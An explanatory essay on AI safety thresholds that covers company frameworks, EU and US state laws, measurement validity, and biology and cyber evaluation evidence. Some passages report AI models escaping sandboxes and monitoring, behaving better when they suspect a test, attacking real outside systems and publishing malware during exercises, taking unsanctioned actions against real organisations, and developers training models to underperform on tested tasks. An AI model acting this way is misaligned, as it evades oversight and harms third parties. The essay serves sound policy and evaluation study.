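# When disputed AI safety measures should trigger binding decisions

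## How safety thresholds bind AI developers today

An AI safety threshold is a rule that places a duty on a developer once a measure of a model, or of the risk it poses, reaches a stated level. The duty may be to file a report, add safeguards, limit who can use the model, or stop building it. Companies write these rules into frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that link what their most capable ("frontier") models can do to the precautions the company will take. Lawmakers in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have written such rules into statutes. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company policies by the AI-testing nonprofit METR, lists shared elements that include conditions for halting development and a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, though no two policies are the same.

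The first problem with these rules is that nobody can directly observe whether a model is "able to help carry out a large cyberattack". Developers have to infer it from something else, usually a test score.

### One rule in five pieces

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability in cybersecurity, High and Critical. The High rule has five parts, and most other threshold rules have the same structure.

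The first piece is the harm the framework is meant to prevent. OpenAI calls this "severe harm" and defines it as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. At the High level, OpenAI's concern is that a model could automate existing kinds of attack at such volume that attackers gain on defenders. OpenAI also warns that a model able to act alone for long stretches might get past the company's sandboxes (sealed computing environments) and monitoring, and so weaken its control over every other risk.

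The construct, the abstract property that the rule is about, is the ability to remove existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. A model has this ability if it can automate attacks from start to finish on "reasonably hardened" targets, or if it can automate the work of finding "operationally relevant" software flaws and turning them into attacks. The threshold's wording includes no standard for judging either quoted phrase.

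The indicator is what OpenAI measures. It runs automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, on tasks that stand in for the real ability. When it wants more evidence, it orders "deep dives", such as attacks by human experts or studies by outside evaluators. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses and give it the best available tooling. Even so, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, because users may later find ways to elicit more from it.

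The level is the point on the indicator at which the rule takes effect. OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for each automated test in advance, but a score above it shows only that the model may have reached High capability. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, then makes a holistic judgment from all the evidence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written for regulators, acknowledges that on some tests, a low score helps rule out the capability but a high score does not establish it.

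A model that reaches OpenAI's High threshold needs strong security controls during development, safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

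These 2025 thresholds were still in use in late 2026, although OpenAI had announced changes. In August, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from 2023. Two weeks later OpenAI judged its model Astra against the 2025 wording of the Critical cyber threshold. The November safety report on a successor model, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), still sorts capabilities into High and Critical.

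### Compute, capability and risk

Threshold rules differ most in what they measure. A compute threshold counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a standard language model, a common estimate is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (text fragments) in its training data. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations. A developer can calculate this before training begins, and a regulator can check it against hardware records. But it doesn't account for the quality of the training data or the tools someone connects to the finished model.

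A capability threshold, such as OpenAI's High, is based on what a model can do or help a person do. Capability is more closely tied to the danger but much harder to measure, because a test can miss an ability that a determined user would find.

A risk or outcome threshold concerns what happens in the world, meaning how likely and how large a harm is with safeguards in place. OpenAI uses one at release. If a model reaches High capability, OpenAI assesses whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, so two equally capable models can get different verdicts. Some outcome thresholds are met only once an effect can be observed. One of OpenAI's two definitions of Critical self-improvement is a generation's worth of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI rightly calls this a lagging indicator, because nobody can confirm it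 until the acceleration has been under way for months.

Anthropic has a similar rule for automated research. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one way to cross the threshold is a doubling of the rate of AI progress that plausibly stems in large part from automation. A footnote gives an example in which, in a normal year, computing power for training triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain in all. Doubling that rate would produce two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Attributing such a gain to automation is difficult when headcount and spending are also growing.

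### Three companies, three answers on cyber risk

The same model can cross one company's threshold but not another's. For example, a model that reliably finds and exploits the sort of software flaws that real attackers use meets the second of OpenAI's two conditions for its High threshold, even if no one expects more damage as a result.

Google DeepMind defines its cyber threshold partly by expected harm. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the threshold when it gives enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm at a severe scale. Uplift is how much more people can do with the model than without it. An assessor therefore has to consider who would use the model, what tools they already have, and how fast defenders would patch the same flaws. The hypothetical model might well fall short of the threshold. If it did reach it, Google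 DeepMind would prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe enough for its intended use, before making it generally available.

Anthropic's policy, which took its current form in July 2026, sets thresholds for four things: help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and the automation of research. It has no threshold for cyberattacks, so a cyberattack finding that OpenAI would class as Critical would not, by itself, trip any of the four. Anthropic handles risks outside this policy through its Usage Policy and other work, so the missing threshold does not mean that it ignores the danger. But comparing the companies by which of their models have "crossed a threshold" would show more about how the policies are drafted than about the models.

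### What is voluntary

Much of the structure of company frameworks comes from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Each company promised to define the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. No regulator enforces these commitments, and each company chooses its own thresholds.

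The frameworks have since added conditions that are hard to reconcile with such an unconditional promise. OpenAI reserves the right to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, say publicly that it is doing so, and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic has gone further. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, recounts that the company's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic states that it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if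 a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones set the pace. That may be right about incentives, but it leaves a recommendation as the strictest written consequence at several thresholds.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act attaches its heaviest duties for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", and its threshold has the same five pieces. The harm is large-scale damage across the Union. The construct is "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The indicator is training compute, and the level is 10^25 operations. Above that level, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides.

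If the classification stands, the developer must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. These duties do not ban release, but the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer may show compliance by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable by criteria they define themselves.

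California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. The 200-billion-parameter model in the example above would therefore fall under the EU's presumption but outside California's law. Developers of covered models must publish a transparency report when they release a model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework that describes their own thresholds for catastrophic capability, and comply with it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

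California requires large developers to decide for themselves what counts as a dangerous cyber capability and makes their answer enforceable, which in principle turns a voluntary threshold into a legal one. Companies have responded by keeping two sets of documents. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet the Californian and European requirements. It kept its Preparedness Framework as its own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also addresses SB 53's definitions in separate compliance documents.

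OpenAI's commitments differ between its two frameworks, which matters to anyone trying to hold the company to them. The Preparedness Framework says OpenAI will halt development of a model that reaches Critical. The Frontier Governance Framework describes the same cyber capability in nearly the same words, but calls it "Tier 3" and says only that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. The definitions of harm also differ. The Frontier Governance Framework, which is for regulators, counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, while the Preparedness Framework puts the figures at thousands of people and hundreds of billions of dollars. The dollar thresholds differ more than a hundredfold although the capability descriptions are nearly the same, which suggests that OpenAI did not derive the capability level from the size of the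 harm.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the Californian pattern. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to "New York RAISE Act" (November 2026) in the trade publication The Paypers. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that ban.

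Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, it will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, a requirement the other two states lack, according to "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor can check whether a company followed its framework, but that does not show whether the framework's thresholds were any good.

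### Four things to disagree about

People who object to a threshold often argue past one another, because a rule with several pieces can fail in several places.

Some disputes are about what a threshold should measure. OpenAI's High rule is about automating attacks, while Google DeepMind's is about added expected harm. Someone who thinks only added expected harm matters will reject OpenAI's rule. More test data will not change that person's mind, but an argument about how the harm would come about might.

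A dispute over the indicator is more empirical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI worried that material about those vulnerabilities had leaked into the model's training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent ones. In such a dispute, both sides can agree on which ability they fear and still disagree about whether a score reveals it, but better studies can narrow their disagreement.

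European and Californian lawmakers both chose compute as the measure but set different thresholds, at 10^25 and 10^26 operations respectively. Evidence about what models of each size can do can inform the choice of threshold but cannot settle it, because a lower threshold produces more false alarms (restrictions on models that are safe enough) and a higher one misses more hazards. Choosing a threshold also requires deciding how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed hazard.

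People who agree that Astra reached Critical can still disagree about what OpenAI owed the public next, and no cyber benchmark would settle that disagreement. The company had paused some training for two weeks in the summer, after a security incident and the first signs of Critical capability. It kept its largest training run on hold until 28 August while smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. On 3 September it released the model with the safeguards listed in its *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI holds that those safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. A critic could answer that a rule reading "halt further development" required a longer and more complete stop.

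## Stating what a threshold is meant to measure

Anyone drafting a threshold has to decide first whether it is about a criterion or a construct. A criterion is an outcome or performance that people can observe directly, such as how many of a model's attempted break-ins succeed on a given set of computers. A construct, such as "offensive cyber ability", is something people can only infer. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a model that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems. This result is reasonable evidence that the model can also answer questions from a linear algebra textbook, which is a claim about a criterion, since the two kinds of problem draw on similar techniques. It is much weaker evidence that the model reasons as well as a human expert, which is a claim about a construct, because human reasoning also includes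 common sense and adaptability, which Olympiad problems barely test.

Salaudeen and colleagues name the object of the claim, state the claim in full, and then ask whether the evidence supports it. The wider the gap between what testers measured and what someone wants to conclude, the more evidence the conclusion needs. When the evidence falls short, they would often narrow the claim rather than throw out the test, since a poor measure of "dangerous biological ability" may still support a rule about something narrower.

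An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, for example, set a threshold at the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then deploy, weapons of mass destruction. It gave an undergraduate science degree as an example of such a background. If we consider only the making of biological weapons, the rule covers any model that significantly helps people with basic technical training make one. How assessors read that rule matters a great deal because, according to GovAI, Anthropic now commits to keeping at least its "ASL-3" protections, a package of misuse filters, access controls and security measures, on models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do.

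The sentence doesn't specify how much help is significant, what the people would have managed without the model, or how far toward making the weapon they must get. As written, it is a claim about a construct, something testers must infer from other evidence because they will never watch a participant make the weapon.

### Five kinds of validity

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a conclusion drawn from a test. Psychologists distinguish several kinds, five of which matter most for AI thresholds.

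A test has content validity if it includes all the relevant cases. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, but that benchmark uses known software flaws, so the score doesn't measure how well the model finds new ones. OpenAI's High threshold also includes that ability.

A test has predictive validity if its scores forecast a later outcome. A regulator who wants to replace laboratory trials with cheaper computer-based biology tests needs to know whether the scores forecast what novices later achieve in the laboratory, which is not safe to assume. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that access to models made novices 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks. In the laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), access did not raise completion of the main tasks, though few people finished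 them with or without it.

Convergent validity is agreement between different measures of the same construct. If an automated honesty test and experts reading model transcripts both measure deception, they should rank models in much the same order.

Discriminant validity is a measure's ability to tell a construct apart from related ones. The scoring guide in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of research on AI systems escaping human control, includes the example of separating strategic deception from sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. Both produce false statements, but a developer would need different safeguards for each.

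A test result has external validity if it holds outside the test. This is a serious problem when models recognise that they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo in which covert misbehaviour increased when researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation and decreased when they prompted it to think about being evaluated. A clean result from a model that suspects a test is therefore weak evidence of how it behaves with customers.

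### One rule, written two ways

Here is the biological weapons rule as a claim about a criterion:

> A model crosses the threshold if people with a science degree but no laboratory training complete a fixed set of tasks at least twice as often with the model as with the internet alone. The test is a supervised trial in which participants are randomly assigned to one of these two conditions and work with a harmless organism.

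The factor of two is only a placeholder. To apply this rule, an assessor needs to make three inferences:

1. The model caused the difference. Random assignment takes care of this if enough people in each group finish the tasks.
2. The tasks are a fair sample of the laboratory work that the rule covers (content validity).
3. The result would hold for other participants, other laboratories and the version of the model that the public will use (external validity).

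A developer that wants to replace the trial with a computer-based test has to defend a fourth inference, that test scores predict trial results. The trial is feasible. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* used a similar criterion, which was whether participants completed a sequence of tasks modelled on a common genetics procedure.

The same rule as a claim about a construct might read:

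> A model crosses the threshold if it can substantially raise the chance that a person with basic technical training could make a biological weapon.

This version is shorter and closer to what people fear, but it needs more inferences:

1. "Capable" refers to a definite property of the model, and assessors agree on its parts.
2. The tests cover those parts (content validity).
3. Different tests of the capability agree with one another (convergent validity).
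4. High scores do not come from something else, such as remembered answers or a general knack for exams (discriminant validity).
5. The model would give real users the help that it gave in testing (external validity).
6. People who received that help would be substantially more likely to succeed with an actual weapon.

Whichever version a drafter chooses, they should write down the assumptions behind it. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose an "evaluation contract" that ties a measure to a claim by stating the capability of interest, the outcome counted, the opportunities for that outcome, the conditions of use, how the data were produced and what is being compared. They developed the idea for driverless cars. California used to collect reports of how often test cars disengaged from automated driving, and readers were tempted to rank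 companies by them, although the companies tested on different roads in different conditions. Incident reports under the new state AI laws will tempt readers to make the same mistake, because a developer with more users or better monitoring may report more incidents without having a more dangerous model.

### What it takes to measure a construct

The construct version depends on good reasons for treating a test score as a sign of something that can't be observed directly. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s over what those reasons are, and a regulator would ask for different evidence depending on which of the main positions it accepted.

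Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, started from personality tests, for which no adequate criterion existed. They held that a construct gets its meaning from the laws in which it occurs, and they called the system of laws a nomological network. Its laws connect constructs to one another and to things people can observe, and at least some of them must involve observations.

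Their main illustration is an imaginary test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. If the test is used only to predict sweating, the correlation needs no further interpretation. But if someone says the test measures proneness to anxiety, a sceptic can reply that it measures academic ambition. The researcher then compares the scores with other measures. They correlate 0.45 with other students' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with how badly electric shocks disrupt a person's thinking, and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. They barely correlate with social class or career aims, which makes the ambition explanation unlikely. No single correlation settles the question, but together they support the anxiety interpretation.

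On this view, a regulator should require a developer to write down its network before testing. For the biological rule, a small network might contain three predictions that testers could check: models with more of the capability give better advice on failed experiments; novices who use those models make more progress in the laboratory; and removing specialist biology from the training data lowers both results but does not change scores on law exams.

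Writing down the network also exposes disagreements that a shared word can hide. Cronbach and Meehl imagine two researchers who both study "aggressiveness". One means open assault, while the other includes repressed hostility, so the same evidence can convince the second that a test works and the first that it doesn't. Likewise, a regulator who thinks novices fail because they lack hands-on skill and a developer who thinks they fail because they lack information will draw opposite conclusions from the same written test.

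Cronbach and Meehl also show how to set rough limits on how much of a score reflects the construct. Suppose creativity by definition has nothing to do with knowledge. If a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, at least 0.40², or 16%, of the reliable variation in its scores does not reflect creativity. If it also correlates 0.60 with success on a laboratory puzzle that takes some creativity, then tentatively at least 0.60², or 36%, does. The true share therefore lies between 36% and 84%. A regulator could ask for the same calculation with laboratory help in place of creativity and general exam skill in place of arithmetic. But these correlations require scores from many models, and most of the available models will be weaker than the one in question.

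A complete network is too much to require. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists ever followed the advice to quantify validity this way, so the validity of many popular measures remains unknown. Salaudeen and colleagues report that AI research has no explicit network either. Cronbach and Meehl held that nobody should base "terminal decisions" on a test until there is evidence that it is valid. They were thinking of decisions about individual people. The advice is awkward to apply in AI safety, because a regulator who declines to act on an unproven test leaves the model unrestricted.

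Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, extended the idea of validity to cover what people do with scores. He defined it as a judgment about how well evidence and theory support both the interpretations and the actions that people base on scores. A test is less valid if it is too narrow and misses part of what it is meant to measure, as a multiple-choice biology exam misses practical troubleshooting. It is also less valid if irrelevant factors affect the scores. For example, a model's score will be too low if it refuses to answer and too high if it saw the questions in training.

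Messick holds that bad effects count against a test's validity only when they come from a flaw in the test, though he is often summarized as saying that any test with bad effects is invalid. Suppose a threshold restricts a model and vaccine researchers lose access to it. If the model has the dangerous ability, the loss results from the policy, and lawmakers have to decide whether to accept it. If the model scored high only because the answers had leaked, the loss results from a defect in the measurement. A regulator should therefore trace each bad outcome to its source before deciding whether to fix the test or reconsider the rule. Messick's earlier *Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment* (1979) drew a similar line between the scientific question of whether a test measures what people take it to measure and the ethical question of whether to use it for a given purpose.

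Later writers doubted that the line is so clear. Shepard (2016), an education researcher at the University of Colorado Boulder, argues that Messick's table separating interpretation from use, and evidence from consequences, was a mistake because they are inherently entwined. Shepard would organise validation around each particular use of a test. A regulator who agreed would not accept a general certificate that a benchmark is "valid", because evidence that the benchmark is good enough to trigger a report to the government would not show that it is good enough to stop a release.

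Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, rejected most of this framework. They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Correlation is not enough to make a test valid. Newer models tend to do better on both law and biology exams, so a law score might predict a biology score quite well, but that would not make the law exam a test of biology. Borsboom and colleagues want researchers to study how the attribute produces the scores.

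Under this causal definition, the EU's compute threshold of 10^25 does not measure "high-impact capabilities", because training compute helps to cause a model's capabilities, not the other way around. The threshold may still predict those capabilities, but its defenders then need evidence that it predicts them well, and they should expect to revise the figure if developers learn to get more capability from the same compute.

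The definition also casts doubt on some seemingly sound constructs. Uplift, meaning how much a model helps a novice, depends on the novice, the laboratory and what is already on the internet, so it would fall if search engines improved, even if the model stayed the same. It would be cleaner to define the construct as something in the model, such as the accuracy of its laboratory advice, and to treat uplift as a criterion. Overall risk levels are even harder to defend as measurements. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, interprets Anthropic's first policy as a measurement model, in which assessors combine test results, expert attacks and deployment conditions to estimate an unobservable "catastrophic risk", then sort models into ranked safety levels. It is not obvious that any single attribute causes all those inputs. If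 none does, the level is a composite index, and the people who designed it should justify their choice of inputs instead of claiming to have measured something.

The two later views also differ on whether validity comes in degrees. In *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, Messick (1990) calls it "a matter of degree, not all or none", while under the causal definition a test is either valid or not. A regulator can use both views by first rejecting indicators that the dangerous ability does not influence, then judging how much to rely on the rest.

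### The missing criterion

All of these theories assume that researchers can at some point compare test results with real outcomes. Researchers cannot do this for the most serious AI thresholds, because the outcome they would need to observe is a catastrophe. No one may stage a biological attack to see whether a benchmark predicted it, and a regulator who waits for a real attack has failed to prevent it.

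An uneventful record is also weak evidence of low risk. Suppose ten equally risky models each spend a year in public use and none contributes to a catastrophe. At 95% confidence, that record rules out only annual risks above about 26% per model, since a 26% risk would still leave a one-in-twenty chance of ten clean years (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). Even in driving, where crashes happen every day, Lin and colleagues note that it takes hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate a difference in severe outcomes. If AI developers restrict their most dangerous models, a clean record also partly reflects those restrictions.

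A threshold has to use an intermediate criterion, such as a laboratory trial with a harmless organism, in place of an actual attack. Drug regulators do something similar when they accept a biomarker in place of survival, but they can eventually count deaths. AI safety researchers can test how well a benchmark predicts the trial's result, but they can only argue about how well the trial predicts an attack.

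A stand-in for the outcome can be as doubtful as the test it is used to check. Cronbach and Meehl describe a psychiatrist whose ratings serve as the criterion for a test of "compulsive rigidity". Asked about one patient, the psychiatrist admits that the man seemed easy-going but had leaned over to straighten a crooked desk blotter, which tipped the rating towards "rigid". The rating was no better a sample of rigidity than the test. Similarly, when a panel of biologists reads a model's answers and judges that they "would have helped a novice", its verdict is another indicator. It is useful for checking whether different measures agree, but nobody should treat it as the outcome itself.

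Checking every criterion against some more ultimate standard leads to what Cronbach and Meehl, borrowing a phrase, call "infinite frustration". They propose instead that a measure can come to be trusted over the criterion that first validated it. People first judged temperature by touch, and they accepted the thermometer because it roughly agreed with what they felt. It then gave more regular results than touch did, and physicists eventually explained why it worked. By then, no one would have used touch to correct a thermometer. Computer-based biology tests might likewise come to be trusted over laboratory trials, but they would first have to agree with the trials.

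Messick argued that when a criterion study is impossible, other evidence has to carry more weight, especially evidence that the test measures its construct and that the construct is relevant to the outcome of interest. Together, the available evidence must make a compelling case for using the test despite the gaps. OpenAI has a similar requirement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that scores company policies, reports that OpenAI tracks a capability only if it can identify a "causal pathway" from it to severe harm. The review gives OpenAI 25% for outside validation of these accounts of harm, because only the company's own Safety Advisory Group approves them. Relying on internal approval is a serious weakness when there will never be outcome data to correct a bad argument.

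### The case for and against criterion rules

The ultimate criterion can't be measured, so any threshold depends on an uncertain argument about how test results relate to weapons. A criterion rule based on laboratory tasks changes who makes that argument and when. The lawmaker has to argue that the tasks are relevant to weapons, and can do so once, in public, before any particular model is at stake. Under a construct rule, assessors revisit the argument for every model, often inside a company with a planned release date.

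A criterion rule is also easier to check. People who disagree about what makes a model dangerous can still agree on how many participants finished the tasks, and an outside laboratory can repeat the trial. Salaudeen and colleagues, citing the psychometricians Lissitz and Samuelsen, make the related point that a test that reliably predicts an outcome can be valid for that use even if experts dispute what it measures.

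Such a rule can also remain useful after the theory behind it changes. Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern", three months after a full rewrite of the policy. The change may well have been an improvement, but judgments made before and after it are hard to compare. By contrast, a count of how many novices completed a given task in 2026 will mean the same thing in 2030, even if biologists have decided by then that a different task matters more.

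The main objection to a criterion rule is that it covers only what its drafters thought of. A model that gives no help with the chosen tasks may greatly help with others, and it would still pass under the literal text. The construct version would let an assessor act on the unexpected ability.

Developers can also train a model towards a named task. Teaching to the test in schools raises scores, but a developer facing a danger threshold has an incentive to lower them, by making the model do badly on the listed tasks while leaving its other abilities intact. Cronbach and Meehl's discussion of coaching helps to distinguish this from honest safety work. A test is still valid if coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork along with the score, but it has poor validity if coaching improves only the score. By the same reasoning, training should count in the developer's favour only if it removes a dangerous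 ability across the board, rather than just the tested part. To check this, an assessor needs tasks that the developer has not seen.

A drafter can get some of the breadth of a construct rule by defining a large pool of tasks and having an independent body draw a fresh, secret sample for each trial. Cronbach and Meehl similarly describe content validity as systematic sampling from a defined "universe" of items. The sampling makes it harder to train towards particular tasks, and outsiders can still verify the resulting count. But deciding which tasks belong in the pool requires a view of the construct.

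## Testing whether current measures predict harm

### Biology: from exam scores to the laboratory

The evidence on biology came mostly from exams until researchers ran the kind of laboratory trial that a criterion rule would need. Zhang notes that on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult troubleshooting questions, the leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists, even in their own specialities.

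Zhang's own study tested people using models. Ten participants came from fields such as English and philosophy, and 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. They worked on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The 4.16-fold gain in accuracy from using models had a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with models also beat experts without them. One weakness is that the ten non-scientists, who did the six exam-style sets, alternated between working with and without a model in a fixed order, so their tasks were not randomly assigned to the two conditions.

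*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a trial in which 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone for eight weeks on hands-on tasks such as growing cells and producing a harmless virus. A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading models with the safety filters off and 76 to use only the internet. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks.

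The gain on computer-based tasks did not carry over to the main laboratory result. Progress in AI can't explain the difference, because both studies used models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

However, the trial was too small to rule out a real effect. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish, but so few people did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that models make a novice 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The model group also did better on 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 68.8% of its members grew cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059).

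If a regulator had applied the earlier criterion rule, with its factor of two, to this trial, the result would neither have triggered the rule nor ruled out a doubling, because the pooled interval includes both 1 (no help) and 2 (the threshold). If 6.6% of novices succeed unaided, a trial needs about 250 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. If 25% succeed unaided, fewer than 50 per group are enough. But tasks can also be too easy for the rule. In the internet group, 55% managed to grow cells, and no model can double that rate. Anyone drafting such a rule should pilot the tasks before fixing the factor.

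The participants' records help explain why the gains shrank. Models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for one task, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Forty percent of the model group never uploaded an image to a model, and people who used models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. In Zhang's study, too, models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them. A high exam score is good evidence that a model has relevant knowledge, but novices may be unable to use much of it. The laboratory result could also soon be out of date as models improve and people get better at using them, and the researchers warn against treating it as a worst case.

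### Cyber: simulated networks and real ones

The simplest cyber tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model tries to break into a target to retrieve hidden data. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time.

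A cyber range is closer to a real attack because the model has to work its way through a whole simulated network. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. The later version also completed a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. These results soon made part of the International AI Safety Report 2026 out of date. According to TechInformed, the report stated that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without humans.

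Ten attempts can show that a model is able to do something, but they are too few to show how often it will succeed. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with about 26% to 88%. Mythos Preview would have crossed a threshold in April 2026 if the threshold required completing the range at least once. Even the later result would not show whether a threshold of succeeding more than half the time had been crossed.

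The ranges are also easier than many real networks. The attacker starts with access, nobody is defending the network, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once someone has given it access. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which used a different set of ranges, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 31.71% with three tries at each task, and models still struggled to avoid detection. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding active defenders to the tests.

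In 2026, models attacked real systems during tests, which gave some accidental evidence of how well range results carry over to real targets. Anthropic found four incidents in which its models broke into outside systems during security exercises that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's database. These incidents show that some of the skills models display in simulations also work on real systems. But investigators found these cases because something had gone wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often such attacks succeed.

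Range scores also don't show which models will attack outsiders without being asked. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cyber exercise in July 2026. In 10 of them, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, though AISI found no resulting harm. This happened in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and one of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had set up some of the tasks wrongly, so these rates may not apply elsewhere. But a developer that wants a threshold for this behaviour needs to test for it separately.

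Evidence from criminal misuse is harder to interpret. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* covers 832 accounts. About 67% used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, and 6.5% used it to move around inside a network they had already entered. The share that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six. Some of that rise could come from changes in which attackers Anthropic catches. The risk ratings are also difficult to check, since *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) found that common measures such as an attacker's technical sophistication may not indicate how dangerous the attacker is.

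Attacks on victims are even harder to count. *AI Security 2026* (2026), a report by the security company Sophos, notes that AI assistance often leaves no trace in the data defenders collect. A low count of AI-assisted attacks is therefore poor evidence that few are happening.

### Automated research: task length and productivity

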